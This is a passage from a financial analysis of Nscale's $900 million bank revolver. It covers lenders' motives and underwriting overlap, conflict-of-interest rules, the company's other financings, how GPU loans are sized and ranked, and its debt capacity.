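The 2.5% margin in the earlier cost example is not Nscale's, but it allows a rough estimate of how much default risk a bank could accept. On a fully drawn $75 million share, the margin would bring in $1.875 million a year. If a default would cost the bank $45 million, it would break even at a yearly default risk of about 4.2%, before staff costs and the cost of holding capital against the loan.

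Lending is much less attractive to a bank if the borrower leaves the line unused until it is in trouble. The bank earns only $281,250 a year in commitment fees but still has $75 million at risk if the company draws everything shortly before it fails. It would break even at a yearly default risk of about 0.6%. An upfront fee of 0.5%, spread over three years, would raise both break-even rates by about 0.3 percentage points.

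For comparison, companies that S&P rates B, well below investment grade, have defaulted at an average rate of roughly 3% a year. On these assumed terms, a bank could profit from a fully drawn loan to such a company, but it would lose money on a credit line that the company used only in an emergency. The bank might still accept a poor return on the line if the company gave it other business.

### The case that Nscale was a good risk

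Nscale's finances in early July give some support to Payne's claim that the banks had confidence in the company. Nscale had $137.4 million of debt at the end of June. If it had drawn the whole revolver a week later, it would have owed about $1.04 billion, or 7% of the $14.6 billion valuation investors gave it in March. It could therefore have lost most of that value and still been worth more than it owed.

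That margin of safety is less reliable than it looks. The valuation came from one sale of shares. Because Nscale depends on AI spending, its shares could lose their value just when it had trouble repaying its loans. Nscale could also borrow more after July, and it did. The banks' protection therefore depended partly on how much more borrowing the contract allowed.

The banks probably had better information than the public, because lenders in a syndicate normally see forecasts and customer contracts that a private company does not publish. They may have known about contracts that Nscale had not yet announced, though nothing public confirms this. Their agreement to lend is therefore better evidence than an outsider's praise, but outsiders cannot see their reasoning.

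Other lenders' enthusiasm for Nscale is harder to interpret because their loans were tied to particular assets. In February, investors including Blue Owl, Stonepeak and Neuberger offered more than Nscale sought for its $1.4 billion GPU loan, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026). The chips backed that loan, so the investors did not have to rely on Nscale's general financial health alone. The investment-grade ratings that Nscale announced in August likewise applied to two loans for particular sites. A risky company can get a fairly safe loan by setting aside good assets for the lender, but this leaves fewer assets for other creditors.

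### The other work that banks could win

Companies pay banks to find investors, arrange loans and sell their shares, and Nscale was likely to remain a good source of such fees. Dina quotes Nscale's November filing: "We will require additional capital to fund our business."

The largest potential fees were from the stock market listing. Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares, normally earn their fee by buying the shares at a discount and reselling them to investors at the offering price. Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion, according to 杨, so each percentage point of discount would be worth up to $30 million. At the assumed commitment fee of 0.375%, an undrawn $900 million revolver would earn all its lenders together $3.375 million a year, so they would need almost nine years to earn $30 million from it.

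Nscale had not set the underwriters' fee in its September filing. The lead banks would probably take most of it, so a bank near the bottom of the list might earn little from the sale. The prospect of listing fees therefore explains the three lead banks' loans better than it explains those of the other nine lenders.

Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan had been working for Nscale well before July. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026) linked both to a fundraising in January, and Nscale named them as placement agents, which find investors, when it completed the fundraising in March. On 3 February, Reuters' *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nscale had also hired them to prepare its listing. The banks and Nscale declined to comment. Nscale submitted its confidential draft to the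 US regulator on 17 February.

| Date in 2026 | Transaction | Known roles |
|---|---|---|
| February | $1.4 billion GPU loan | Goldman Sachs structured it and found investors |
| March | $2 billion share sale | Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan found investors |
| July | $900 million revolver | Both banks lent, as did Morgan Stanley and at least nine others |
| August | Loans for Texas and North Carolina | Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan each led one |
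| September | Public filing for the listing | Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley were lead bookrunners |

If Reuters' sources were right, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan already had roles in the listing five months before the revolver, so they didn't first get them by lending. Lending may have helped them keep those roles, or Nscale may have expected its main advisers to lend. Morgan Stanley's timing better fits the idea that banks lent to win a role in the listing. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg mentioned it in those early reports, and it appeared as a lender in July and as a lead bookrunner in September. But Nscale may have chosen it privately before July, so the order of the public announcements is weak evidence.

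Goldman Sachs earned its fee on the GPU loan in February by placing it with other investors, but for the revolver in July, it promised to lend its own money. Even if it did so partly to protect its other business with Nscale, it took on the risk of not being repaid, which an adviser does not bear.

### How many lenders became underwriters?

At least six of the twelve named lenders also became underwriters. They are the three lead bookrunners plus RBC, Bank of America and Mizuho, which Rijo lists among ten other bookrunners. This count treats each banking group as one bank, because groups often lend and sell shares through legally separate companies. Bank of America, for example, sells shares through BofA Securities.

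The true overlap could be as high as twelve. Rijo names only one other bookrunner, Cantor, so six of the ten are unnamed, as are the nine co-managers, which have a smaller part in the sale. The other six lenders (MUFG, Crédit Agricole, Deutsche Bank, SMBC, TD and KeyBank) could all be among those 15.

Rijo's figures add up to 22 underwriters, and 杨 gives the same total. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) puts the total at 23. Even if there were only 22, at least ten were not among the named lenders. A bank therefore did not have to join the revolver to get a place in the share sale, unless all of these underwriters were lenders that Nscale left off its July list.

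Some overlap between Nscale's lenders and underwriters would be likely even if it had chosen them separately, because J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley regularly lead large American listings and also lend to large companies. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the banks won the underwriting work by lending.

### Does lending win underwriting work?

Research on other companies suggests that lending to a company helps a bank win work selling its shares and bonds, though studies disagree about how much. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006), in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, studied 16,625 US sales of shares and bonds between December 1993 and June 2002. They found that the best predictor of which bank would lead a sale was the strength of its earlier underwriting and lending relationships with the company. They found no evidence that favorable reports by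 a bank's analysts won it business.

Lending seems to help banks win underwriting work more when investors know the company less well. *Do Bank Relationships Affect the Firm's Underwriter Choice in the Corporate-Bond Underwriting Market?* (Yasuda, 2005) studied the US market after regulators let commercial banks into it. Companies were more likely to choose banks that had lent to them, even after allowing for differences in fees. The effect was strongest for first-time issuers and companies with low credit ratings. Nscale was also selling securities to the public for the first time, although it was selling shares rather than bonds.

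*On the Benefits of Concurrent Lending and Underwriting* (Drucker and Puri, 2005) compared share sales by listed companies whose underwriter also lent to them around the same time with sales where it did not. Companies that used one bank for both paid lower underwriting fees and lower loan margins, especially if they had weak credit ratings. The banks were more likely to win current and later business. If the same happened here, the banks may have given Nscale a better price than its credit alone would have earned.

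*So What Do I Get?* (Bharath, Dahiya, Saunders and colleagues, 2007) found that lending to a company helps a bank win the company's later loans much more than its underwriting work. A bank that had lent to a company before had a 42% chance of providing its next loan, compared with 3% for a bank that had not. Past lenders were also more likely to win underwriting work, but the difference was too small to matter much economically.

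None of these studies can fully separate the effect of a loan from the reasons a company chose the bank. A company may prefer a large bank for both jobs because the bank has many investor clients or knows the industry. The studies make it plausible that future fees influenced Nscale's lenders, but they do not show how much.

Since 1970, US federal law has also generally barred banks from making a loan conditional on the customer buying underwriting services. A company may still reward its lenders, and it may tell banks that it will favor those that lend. Such an informal expectation would leave little trace in a loan contract.

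### When share sale money repays the underwriters

A bank that both lends to a company and underwrites its shares can have a conflict of interest. Suppose the bank starts to doubt that the company can repay its loan. If the bank helps the company sell shares and the company repays the loan with the proceeds, the bank passes the risk on to the new shareholders. But the bank, as underwriter, should be investigating the company on those investors' behalf.

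Rule 5121 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities firms, covers share sales in which an underwriter has a conflict of interest, according to *Key Regulatory Considerations for IPOs* (2026), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding. One such conflict exists if the company intends to use at least 5% of the net proceeds, not counting the underwriters' pay, to reduce or repay loans from one underwriter and its affiliates.

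The rule allows such a sale, but the prospectus, which describes the shares to investors, must prominently disclose the conflict. In a first listing, the bank mainly responsible for managing the sale must also be free of conflicts, or a qualified independent underwriter must help prepare the prospectus and carry out its own checks. A conflicted firm also needs a customer's written approval before buying the shares for an account whose investments it chooses.

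Whether the revolver could trigger the rule depends on how the banks divided it and how much the sale raised. If the sale raised $3 billion after fees, the threshold would be $150 million for each bank. With equal shares, repaying the full $900 million would send each bank only $75 million, or 2.5% of the proceeds. A bank would need to hold at least a sixth of the revolver to reach the threshold through that loan alone, though repayment of its other loans would also count. If the sale raised $1.5 billion or less after fees, repaying the whole revolver would bring all twelve equal lenders to or above the threshold.

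Nscale's stated plans do not include repaying the banks. In the September filing, quoted by Rijo, Nscale said it would use the money for "general corporate purposes", including data center projects, technology, working capital and operating expenses. Under that wording, the loan repayment part of the rule would not apply. But "general corporate purposes" is broad enough to include a later repayment, and Nscale had not stated how much it expected to raise. The price range was still blank in the November amendment, according to EconoTimes. If Nscale decides to repay the revolver from the sale, a later version of the prospectus should include that plan.

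The listing also gave the banks a possible source of repayment that did not depend on Nscale's profits. A $3 billion share sale would raise more than three times the full revolver, so lenders that expected it to succeed could regard the loan as fairly safe. The lead underwriters were in a good position to judge the sale's chances, though they also had an interest in being optimistic.

### What the banks risk on money they have not lent

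Companies can draw on unused credit lines quickly and at the worst time for banks, as they did in March 2020. Li, Strahan and Zhang (2020), in *Banks as Lenders of First Resort*, found that this demand fell most heavily on the largest banks, because they serve the largest companies. Those banks had entered the crisis with plenty of capital, and they met the demand with help from new deposits and emergency support from the Federal Reserve. A slump confined to AI companies might not bring in the same deposits or official help, but it would probably be much smaller.

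Problems at one bank can put pressure on the others in a syndicate. Ivashina and Scharfstein (2010) found in *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008* that banks cut new lending by more if they had shared more credit lines with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008. These banks were more exposed to companies that rushed to draw on their remaining lenders. A bank in Nscale's syndicate could likewise face a larger request for funds if Nscale feared losing access to the other banks' money.

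Nscale may be especially likely to draw on the revolver when credit is scarce. Its February loan came from investment firms, which tend to lend less in bad times. If Nscale could no longer get new chip loans but still had buildings to finish, it would have good reason to borrow from the banks instead. Every lender in the syndicate would then have more money at risk in a weaker company.

Official views of this risk changed as AI companies borrowed more. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis because companies had not financed the boom with debt. Two months later, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies' use of debt was growing quickly. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over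 five years, with about half financed from outside the companies, mostly through debt. If AI share prices fell sharply, losses on those loans could spread the damage. In *Financing the AI Boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also described a shift from cash to debt, with investment funds providing a growing share of the loans.

Banks can also be exposed to those funds. In its October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF put US and European banks' exposure to investment funds and other nonbank financial companies at about $4.5 trillion. Most of that has nothing to do with AI. But a bank could lend to Nscale directly and also to a fund that holds Nscale's chip loans, so it could have more at risk than its share of the revolver.

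For the biggest lenders, the revolver is a small risk. J.P. Morgan has more than $300 billion of shareholders' equity, which absorbs a bank's losses, so a $75 million share would be less than 0.03% of it. For KeyBank's parent, with roughly $20 billion of equity, the same share would be almost 0.4%. A large bank can afford to make a loan of this size mainly to keep a client, so its participation is weaker evidence of confidence than The Next Web suggested. KeyBank's participation may be stronger evidence, if it committed a similar amount and had less to gain from the listing.

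The banks seem to have thought Nscale would probably be able to repay them, whether from its business, a share sale or new borrowing. They could think that without being confident that Nscale will become profitable or that its shares are worth buying. The interest margin, the collateral and each bank's share of the facility would show how much risk the banks saw and how much of it they were willing to keep.

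## What is the money for, and how does it fit with Nscale's other financing?

Nscale has to pay for chips, power and buildings months before a customer pays rent on them. A revolver suits this gap because the company can repay the money when the customer pays, then borrow it again for the next site. Nscale hasn't said it uses its revolver this way, and in its July release it promised only "flexible liquidity" for its build-out. But its other loans mostly pay for particular chips or sites, and they probably leave some early bills uncovered.

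### The months before a customer pays

Spending on a new site usually starts with land and power. The grid company may want a deposit or a letter of credit before it begins work on a connection. Builders send bills as construction goes on, and a chip supplier may ask for part of the price when it takes the order. Engineers then install and test the chips, and the customer usually starts paying rent only after it has accepted the finished cluster.

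Nscale's site at Narvik shows how long this can take. According to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026), Nscale agreed with Microsoft in April 2026 to expand the campus to 230 megawatts and to deploy more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs there in 2027. Under that plan, the first of those GPUs would be installed at least eight months after the agreement.

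This example uses assumed figures, not Nscale's. A company orders a $1 billion cluster and draws $200 million from its revolver at month 0 to pay the deposit. When the chips arrive, it pays the other $800 million with a term loan. At month 8 the customer prepays $200 million of rent, which the company uses to repay the revolver. At 6.5% interest, the draw costs $200 million × 6.5% × 8/12, or about $8.7 million, which is less than 1% of the cluster's price.

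The term loan's lenders would not normally pay the deposit, because before delivery there are no chips for them to seize. The company has only a claim on the supplier.

Nscale could instead pay the deposit from its own cash. If that cash was earning 4%, it would give up about $5.3 million of interest over the eight months. It would also keep paying a commitment fee on the undrawn $200 million, which comes to $0.5 million at 0.375%. Using the revolver therefore costs about $2.8 million more than using cash, but leaves the $200 million in the bank. Nscale held almost $3.6 billion of cash at the end of September, so it could have paid several such deposits without borrowing.

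A $900 million revolver could cover the deposits on four of these clusters at once, with $100 million to spare. A late prepayment then affects more than one cluster. The table shows what happens if the customer for Cluster 1 pays at month 11 instead of month 8, assuming the company wants to order a cluster every two months and has no other cash for deposits.

| Month | Every customer pays on time | Cluster 1's customer pays three months late |
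|---|---|---|
| 6 | Company orders Cluster 4; $800 million drawn | Same |
| 8 | Cluster 1's prepayment pays for Cluster 5's deposit | Only $100 million is undrawn, so Cluster 5 waits |
| 10 | Cluster 2's prepayment pays for Cluster 6's deposit | Cluster 2's prepayment goes to Cluster 5, so Cluster 6 waits |
| 11 | No change | Cluster 1's prepayment arrives and pays for Cluster 6's deposit |
| 12 | Cluster 3's prepayment pays for Cluster 7's deposit | Same |

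The extra interest on the late $200 million is only $3.25 million. The delay to the other clusters costs more. Cluster 5 starts two months late and Cluster 6 one month late, so if each would have brought in $25 million a month, the company waits for $75 million of rent. A customer whose contract sets a delivery date might also claim compensation or cancel. The company could have avoided all of this with $100 million of spare cash at month 8, which is one reason for a builder to hold cash as well as a credit line.

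### Nscale's fundraising since September 2025

Nscale announced eight large financings in 12 months. Three raised money for general use in return for shares or a promise of shares, and one was a convertible loan. The other four were bank or investor loans, each for a named site or a set of chips, except the July revolver.

| Date announced | Financing | Amount | Main providers named | Stated or usual use |
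|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series B shares | $1.1 billion | Aker, Point72, Nvidia, Nokia | General |
| October 2025 | Advance payment for Series C shares | $433 million | Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia | General |
| February 2026 | Delayed draw term loan | Up to $1.4 billion | PIMCO, Blue Owl, LuminArx | GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK |
| March 2026 | Series C shares | $2 billion | Aker, 8090 Industries | General |
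| May 2026 | Narvik project financing | Up to $790 million | ABN AMRO, DNB, Eksfin, Nordea, SEB | Data center in Norway |
| July 2026 | Revolver | Up to $900 million | Twelve named banks | Build-out in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific |
| August 2026 | Two delayed draw term loans | Up to $3.05 billion | J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs as arrangers | GPUs and equipment in Texas and North Carolina |
| September 2026 | Convertible notes | $3.36 billion | Third Point, Nvidia | General |

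The amounts add up to about $13 billion, which is more than Nscale had received, because the loan figures are upper limits and part of the September money was still to come. The $2 billion Series C may also include the $433 million advance, since companies sometimes count such money again when it turns into shares. The revolver is about 15% of the $6.14 billion of bank and investor loans in the table.

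Nscale (2026) announced the Narvik loan on 11 May, and Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) almost certainly describes the same loan, since the amount and the five lenders match. The loan would be easy to count twice because the Latham announcement appeared on 25 August, between the revolver and the American loans.

Nscale expected to raise its next large sum through a stock market listing, which it had planned for 2026. On 4 December, Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that Nscale was now considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March. The same sources said the listing would also make it easier for Nscale to borrow.

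### Money from shareholders

Selling shares is a company's most flexible way to raise money, because the company owes the buyers no interest or repayment. The buyers of Nscale's Series B and Series C shares profit only if Nscale pays dividends or they can sell the shares for more than they paid. Rijo notes that Nscale has never paid a dividend and doesn't expect to.

Several of the investors make equipment for data centers. Nscale listed Dell, Lenovo, Nokia and Nvidia among its backers in March. If Nscale buys from them, some of their investment comes back to them as sales.

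The October 2025 advance was a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"). The investor pays now and receives shares, often at a discount for paying early, when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. A SAFE usually has no interest or maturity date. Nscale (2025) called this one a "Pre-Series C SAFE", and the Series C followed about five months later.

Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. If the company lists and the notes convert, their holders become shareholders and the company does not have to repay them in cash. Otherwise, it has to repay the notes when they fall due, from whatever cash it has then. Nscale (2026) announced its notes on 25 September, a week after it filed publicly for the listing. Investors often buy such notes expecting a listing soon, so a delay can leave a company with the debt for longer than planned.

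The note holders' eventual stake in Nscale depends on the price at which the notes convert. Eastmoney reported that management had hoped for a valuation of more than $30 billion at the listing, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. If all $3.36 billion converted at the listing valuation, with no discount, the holders would get about 10% of the company at $30 billion and about 17% at $16 billion. These percentages exclude the new shares Nscale would sell in the listing.

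Nvidia's share of the notes is larger than it first appeared. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*, reported that Nscale had sought $3.5 billion and that $1 billion from Nvidia was still to come. In November, Dina reported that Nvidia had committed $2 billion in all, about 60% of the round. Most of the money was therefore to come from Nscale's chip supplier, although Third Point, an American investment firm, led the round. The investment does not require Nvidia to give Nscale priority for its chips or a better price.

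### Loans for chips and sites

The February loan is the Nscale loan most like the term loan in the example. Nscale draws it as it deploys hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*, so it does not pay full interest on money it does not need yet. Suppose $800 million of chips arrive in four equal deliveries, a month apart. At 7% interest, drawing $200 million for each delivery would save about $7 million compared with drawing it all at the first delivery, before any fee on the undrawn amount.

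Lenders on this kind of loan expect repayment from the rent that customers pay for the chips. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else. The borrower can't use the loan for salaries or for land at another site, and it can't reborrow what it has repaid.

Nscale (2026) said the February loan would finance "a portion" of its GPU purchases, so it had to find the rest elsewhere. The loan covers clusters for customers that had already signed contracts, but it also provides "additional liquidity for pipeline clusters", presumably ones without a signed customer. That makes it somewhat more flexible than the usual loan for AI chips, which requires a customer contract or a guarantee. Nscale did not say how much of the $1.4 billion it could use for pipeline clusters.

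The Narvik loan is a project financing, which means the lenders expect repayment mainly from the income of one data center. Their security is normally that site, its contracts, its bank accounts and the shares in the company that owns it. This kind of loan suits a building, which can earn rent for decades, better than chips, which lose value within a few years. According to Latham & Watkins, the Narvik financing consists of a $725 million term loan and a $65 million revolver. A revolver inside a project financing usually pays only for that project's needs, such as a tax bill due before a refund arrives, so Nscale probably could not use this one for a deposit in Texas.

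The Narvik lenders could also provide another $790 million for a 115-megawatt expansion through an accordion, an option to increase the loan. They have not committed to it, so part of the expansion's cost had no lender when Nscale announced the loan.

### How lenders size and price a GPU loan

A lender starts with the customer's contract, because it expects the rent to repay the loan before the contract ends. It subtracts the cost of running the cluster from the yearly rent and then requires a safety margin, the coverage ratio. At a ratio of 1.3, the cluster must bring in $1.30 after running costs for every $1 of interest and repayment due. The lender can then work out the largest loan that those payments would repay:

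Loan = (yearly cash after running costs ÷ coverage ratio) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the length of the contract in years, assuming the borrower makes the same payment at the end of each year.

In the earlier example of a $1 billion cluster, again with assumed figures, the customer pays $300 million a year for five years, after a credit for the $200 million it paid in advance. Power, staff and rent on the building cost $40 million a year, which leaves $260 million. At a ratio of 1.3, the cluster can support loan payments of $200 million a year, enough to repay an $820 million loan at 7% interest. The table shows how much smaller the loan would be with a shorter contract or a less reliable customer.

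| Contract | Coverage ratio | Interest rate | Largest yearly payment | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, strong customer | 1.3 | 7% | $200 million | $820 million |
| Four years, strong customer | 1.3 | 7% | $200 million | $677 million |
| Five years, weaker customer | 1.6 | 9% | $162.5 million | $632 million |

Lenders often also cap the loan at a share of the cluster's cost. With an 80% cap, the strong five-year contract would support a loan of $800 million rather than $820 million, which is the amount in the example. With the weaker customer, the company would have to find another $168 million. It could borrow that from a revolver, but no prepayment would arrive at month 8 to repay it. The debt might stay outstanding for years, leaving the company less for the next deposit.

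The interest rate also depends on the customer. If Microsoft has agreed to rent a cluster, the lender's main risk is that Nscale fails to build or run it, since Microsoft can almost certainly pay. If the customer is a start-up, the lender also has to consider whether it will survive for five years, and what the used chips would be worth if it did not. Their resale price is hard to predict because Nvidia keeps releasing faster chips, so lenders usually want the borrower to repay most or all of the loan during the contract instead of leaving a large payment for the end.

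Nscale has published little of the information needed for this calculation on its own loans. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* reports that the company did not disclose the interest rates, maturity dates or amounts drawn at the start for its two American loans in August.

### What the investment-grade ratings cover

The August loans have ratings that Nscale as a whole might not get, because a rating agency can rate a loan separately from the company that arranged it. The company usually makes this possible by setting up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a subsidiary that owns one project and does nothing else. The borrower for the Texas loan is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC (Nscale, 2026). If an SPV has a financially strong customer and pays its lenders before its parent, it can be a much safer borrower than a young company that loses money.

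Nscale did not publish the grades, which could be anywhere from AAA, the highest, to BBB−, one step above what investors call junk. It did say both ratings had a stable outlook, which means the agency does not expect to change them soon, though it can.

The ratings do not apply to the July revolver or the convertible notes, and they are not opinions on Nscale's shares. Even with the ratings, the SPV depends on Nscale if Nscale's engineers run the cluster. If Nscale failed, the lenders would need another operator to keep the machines working and the customer paying.

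A high rating also doesn't mean a loan is large enough to finish a site. The Ward County loan provides up to $1.85 billion for GPU systems that will use about 275 megawatts, or $6.7 million per megawatt. The loan for Madison, North Carolina, provides up to $1.2 billion for a site of up to 40 megawatts, or $30 million per megawatt. At the Madison rate, equipping Ward County would cost about $8.25 billion, more than four times its loan.

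This comparison is rough because the Madison loan also pays for converting the building, and the two sites may use different chips. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily. The Texas loan probably covers only part of the equipment, and the rest would have to come from customers, shareholders or other lenders. A small loan against a large project is also safer for the lender, which may have helped the Texas loan get its rating.

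The research company Sacra lists a Microsoft contract worth up to $14 billion for about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Texas. Nscale did not name a customer when it announced the Ward County loan, but the loan pays partly for the same model of chip, so the contract could be for that site. If so, the expected rent would be several times the loan.

### Who gets paid first

A lender to the parent normally ranks behind an SPV's lenders on the project's assets, even if both loans are called "senior", because that label ranks a loan only against the same company's other debts. This applies to the July revolver's banks if they lent to the parent and have no guarantee from the SPVs.

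The order matters well before anyone misses a payment. In the example, the $1 billion cluster earns $260 million a year after running costs and owes about $195 million a year on its $800 million loan. The SPV can pass the other $65 million to the parent, which can use it to pay interest on the revolver. But project lenders often stop these transfers if the coverage ratio drops below a set level. Suppose that level is 1.2, and a rise in power prices cuts the cluster's yearly cash to $230 million, lowering the ratio to 1.18. The SPV can still make every payment on its own loan, but it has to keep the remaining $35 million instead of passing it to the parent.

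If a project fails, the parent's losses depend on whether it guaranteed the loan. Suppose a parent has two SPVs that each owe $800 million. One SPV's assets sell for $1 billion, which leaves $200 million for the parent, but the other's sell for only $600 million. The parent has $300 million of its own cash and has drawn $900 million from an unsecured revolver.

If the parent didn't guarantee the failed project's loan, the project's lenders can't recover their $200 million loss from the parent. The parent has $500 million to pay the revolver's banks, which are owed $900 million, so they recover about 56 cents on the dollar. If the parent did guarantee the loan, the project's lenders can claim their $200 million alongside the banks. The same $500 million then has to cover $1.1 billion of claims, and the banks recover about $409 million, or 45 cents on the dollar.

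Nscale did not mention a parent guarantee when it announced the August loans. Parent companies often guarantee at least that they will finish construction, because an unfinished data center earns nothing. Such a guarantee usually ends once the site passes its tests, so the revolver's banks could face the most competition for the parent's cash when Nscale is building the most.

The convertible notes probably rank equally with the revolver or below it. Unsecured debts of the same company rank equally unless a contract ranks one below the other, and buyers of convertible notes often accept a lower rank because they hope to own shares. If the revolver has collateral, its banks would be repaid first from it.

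### Where the revolver could go

Nscale has not linked the revolver to any site or purchase, so the uses below are only possibilities.

The timing best fits the projects in Texas and North Carolina. The revolver closed eight weeks before the two American loans, so Nscale could have used it to order equipment in July and repaid it from those loans at the end of August. This would be an ordinary use of a revolver, provided the term loans allowed Nscale to recover money it had already spent. In Ward County, Nscale could also use the revolver to pay some of the costs that the term loan seems too small to cover.

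Nscale needs the Rubin chips at Narvik for 2027. The $790 million project loan is about $7.3 million per megawatt for a 108-megawatt data center, which looks closer to the cost of the building alone than to the cost of the building with its GPUs. Assuming the chips cost $50,000 each, including networking and cooling, 30,000 would cost $1.5 billion. A 20% deposit would be $300 million, a third of the revolver. The February loan also covers Norway and might pay for some of these chips when they arrive.

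Some of the money could also go to Portugal. Sacra lists a contract to supply Microsoft with 12,600 GPUs at Start Campus, a data center site there, and the February loan pays for only part of such purchases.

Nscale may have less to spend on in the UK than it did in July, because Microsoft has since cancelled a data center project there, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. A lender that finances chips for one contract can usually refuse further draws when that contract ends. Nscale could still use an undrawn revolver in another country, as long as the cancellation did not breach one of the revolver's covenants.

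The revolver's stated purpose includes the Asia-Pacific region, which none of the site loans in the table covers. Sacra says an alliance with Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, helps Nscale sell its services in Southeast Asia. If Nscale built there, it would have to pay the early costs from the revolver or its own cash until it arranged a local loan.

The revolver is far too small to fund Nscale's largest project, the Monarch campus in West Virginia for Anthropic. According to Eastmoney, Nscale has to raise $30 billion or more for the project, and the full revolver would cover at most 3% of that. The revolver could pay for early work on the site, but the banks might be reluctant to have Nscale use it that way before other lenders had committed the rest of the money.

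## Can Nscale carry its debt, and what could go wrong?

Nscale can probably carry the debt it already has, but it can't finish the data centers it has promised without raising far more money. On 30 September 2026 it had $5.52 billion of debt and $3.58 billion of cash, so its net debt was $1.94 billion. One project, for Anthropic, needs at least another $30 billion.

### The accounts up to September

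The September figures come from the November amendment to Nscale's Form S-1. They are preliminary, and EconoTimes notes that Nscale's auditor, KPMG, had not audited or reviewed them. The table compares each figure with the full $900 million revolver.

| Figure | Amount | $900 million as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, end of 2025 | $78.9 million | 11.4 |
| Debt, 30 June 2026 | $137.4 million | 6.6 |
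| Debt, 30 September 2026 | $5,516 million | 0.16 |
| Cash, 30 September 2026 | $3,576 million | 0.25 |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $307.5 million | 2.9 |
| Operating loss, same period | $837.5 million | 1.1 |
| Net loss, same period | $1,692 million | 0.53 |

Revenue is growing quickly, from about $37 million in the first quarter to just over $100 million in the second, according to The Next Web. The nine-month total implies $167 million in the third. Nscale attributed much of the first-half growth to new GPUs in Portugal and Norway.

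Costs have grown about as fast as revenue. In the first half of 2026, Nscale spent $189.6 million to provide its services, excluding depreciation, and took in $140.6 million in revenue from them. That is $1.35 of cost for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.38 in 2025. Costs may exceed revenue partly because Nscale has to pay for buildings, power and staff before a new site earns its full rent, but the accounts do not yet show that Nscale becomes more profitable as it grows.

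The net loss makes the business look worse than it is. About $854 million of it arose below the operating line, where companies record interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. Interest can explain only a small part of that amount. Nscale owed very little before the third quarter, and even if it had owed the full $5.5 billion throughout that quarter at 10%, the interest would have been about $138 million.

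Most of the rest is probably a non-cash charge on promises to issue shares. If a company takes $100 million from an investor in return for shares to be issued later, and the value of those shares rises to $150 million, the company may have to record a $50 million loss without paying out any cash. Nscale had sold such promises, and its valuation was rising. The same pattern appears in the first nine months of 2025, when its net loss was $366 million larger than its operating loss.

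The operating loss is therefore a better guide to how quickly Nscale is using cash, though it also includes depreciation, a non-cash expense. It averaged $93 million a month. At that rate, the cash Nscale held in September would last more than three years, and drawing the full revolver would add almost ten months.

Construction uses cash much faster. Nscale's debt rose by $5.38 billion in the third quarter, but it ended the quarter with only $3.58 billion of cash. If it received all the new debt in cash, it spent at least $1.8 billion in three months, not counting the cash it already had. Even if the whole nine-month operating loss fell in that quarter, it would leave about $1 billion of other spending, presumably mainly on chips, buildings and deposits. That $1 billion is a rough minimum for capital spending, because suppliers may have financed some equipment directly and the accounts may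 value the convertible notes at more than Nscale received for them.

The convertible notes probably make up about $2.4 billion of the September debt, if Nvidia's last $1 billion had not yet arrived. The other $3.1 billion or so would be loans for chips and sites, older debts and anything drawn on the revolver. A stock market listing could turn the notes into shares, but Nscale has to repay the loans in cash.

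### $105.8 billion of contracts, mostly for sites not yet running

In the November filing, Nscale reported $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts. Only about $6.4 billion of that, or 6%, was active, presumably meaning that service had started. At the end of 2025, according to Dina, the total was $38.0 billion, of which $0.5 billion was active. Nscale has therefore begun to turn contracts into working capacity, but it has been signing them much faster than it can build.

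These totals cover several years of payments. The contracts last 5.7 years on average, according to the news site Forkast. If the active contracts last about as long, they are worth roughly $1.1 billion a year.

That gives a rough estimate of how much debt the working sites could support. Suppose Nscale keeps 75% of the active revenue after running costs, and lenders require a coverage ratio of 1.3 and charge 7% interest. The earlier formula for a GPU loan gives a limit of about $3.0 billion, well above the net debt of $1.94 billion. If Nscale kept only 50%, the limit would fall to about $2.0 billion, barely above the net debt. If Nscale spends its cash on sites that do not open, the working sites will have to support the full $5.5 billion of debt, which exceeds the limit in both cases.

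The 75% comes from Nscale's pitch to investors. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company was telling them it could produce about $18.1 billion of revenue a year and $13.6 billion of adjusted earnings, which usually exclude interest and depreciation. Dividing the $103.4 billion of contracts it had at the end of August by 5.7 years also gives $18.1 billion, so the projection seems to be based on every contract running in full at once. Nscale's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $668 million a year, about one twenty-seventh of the projection.

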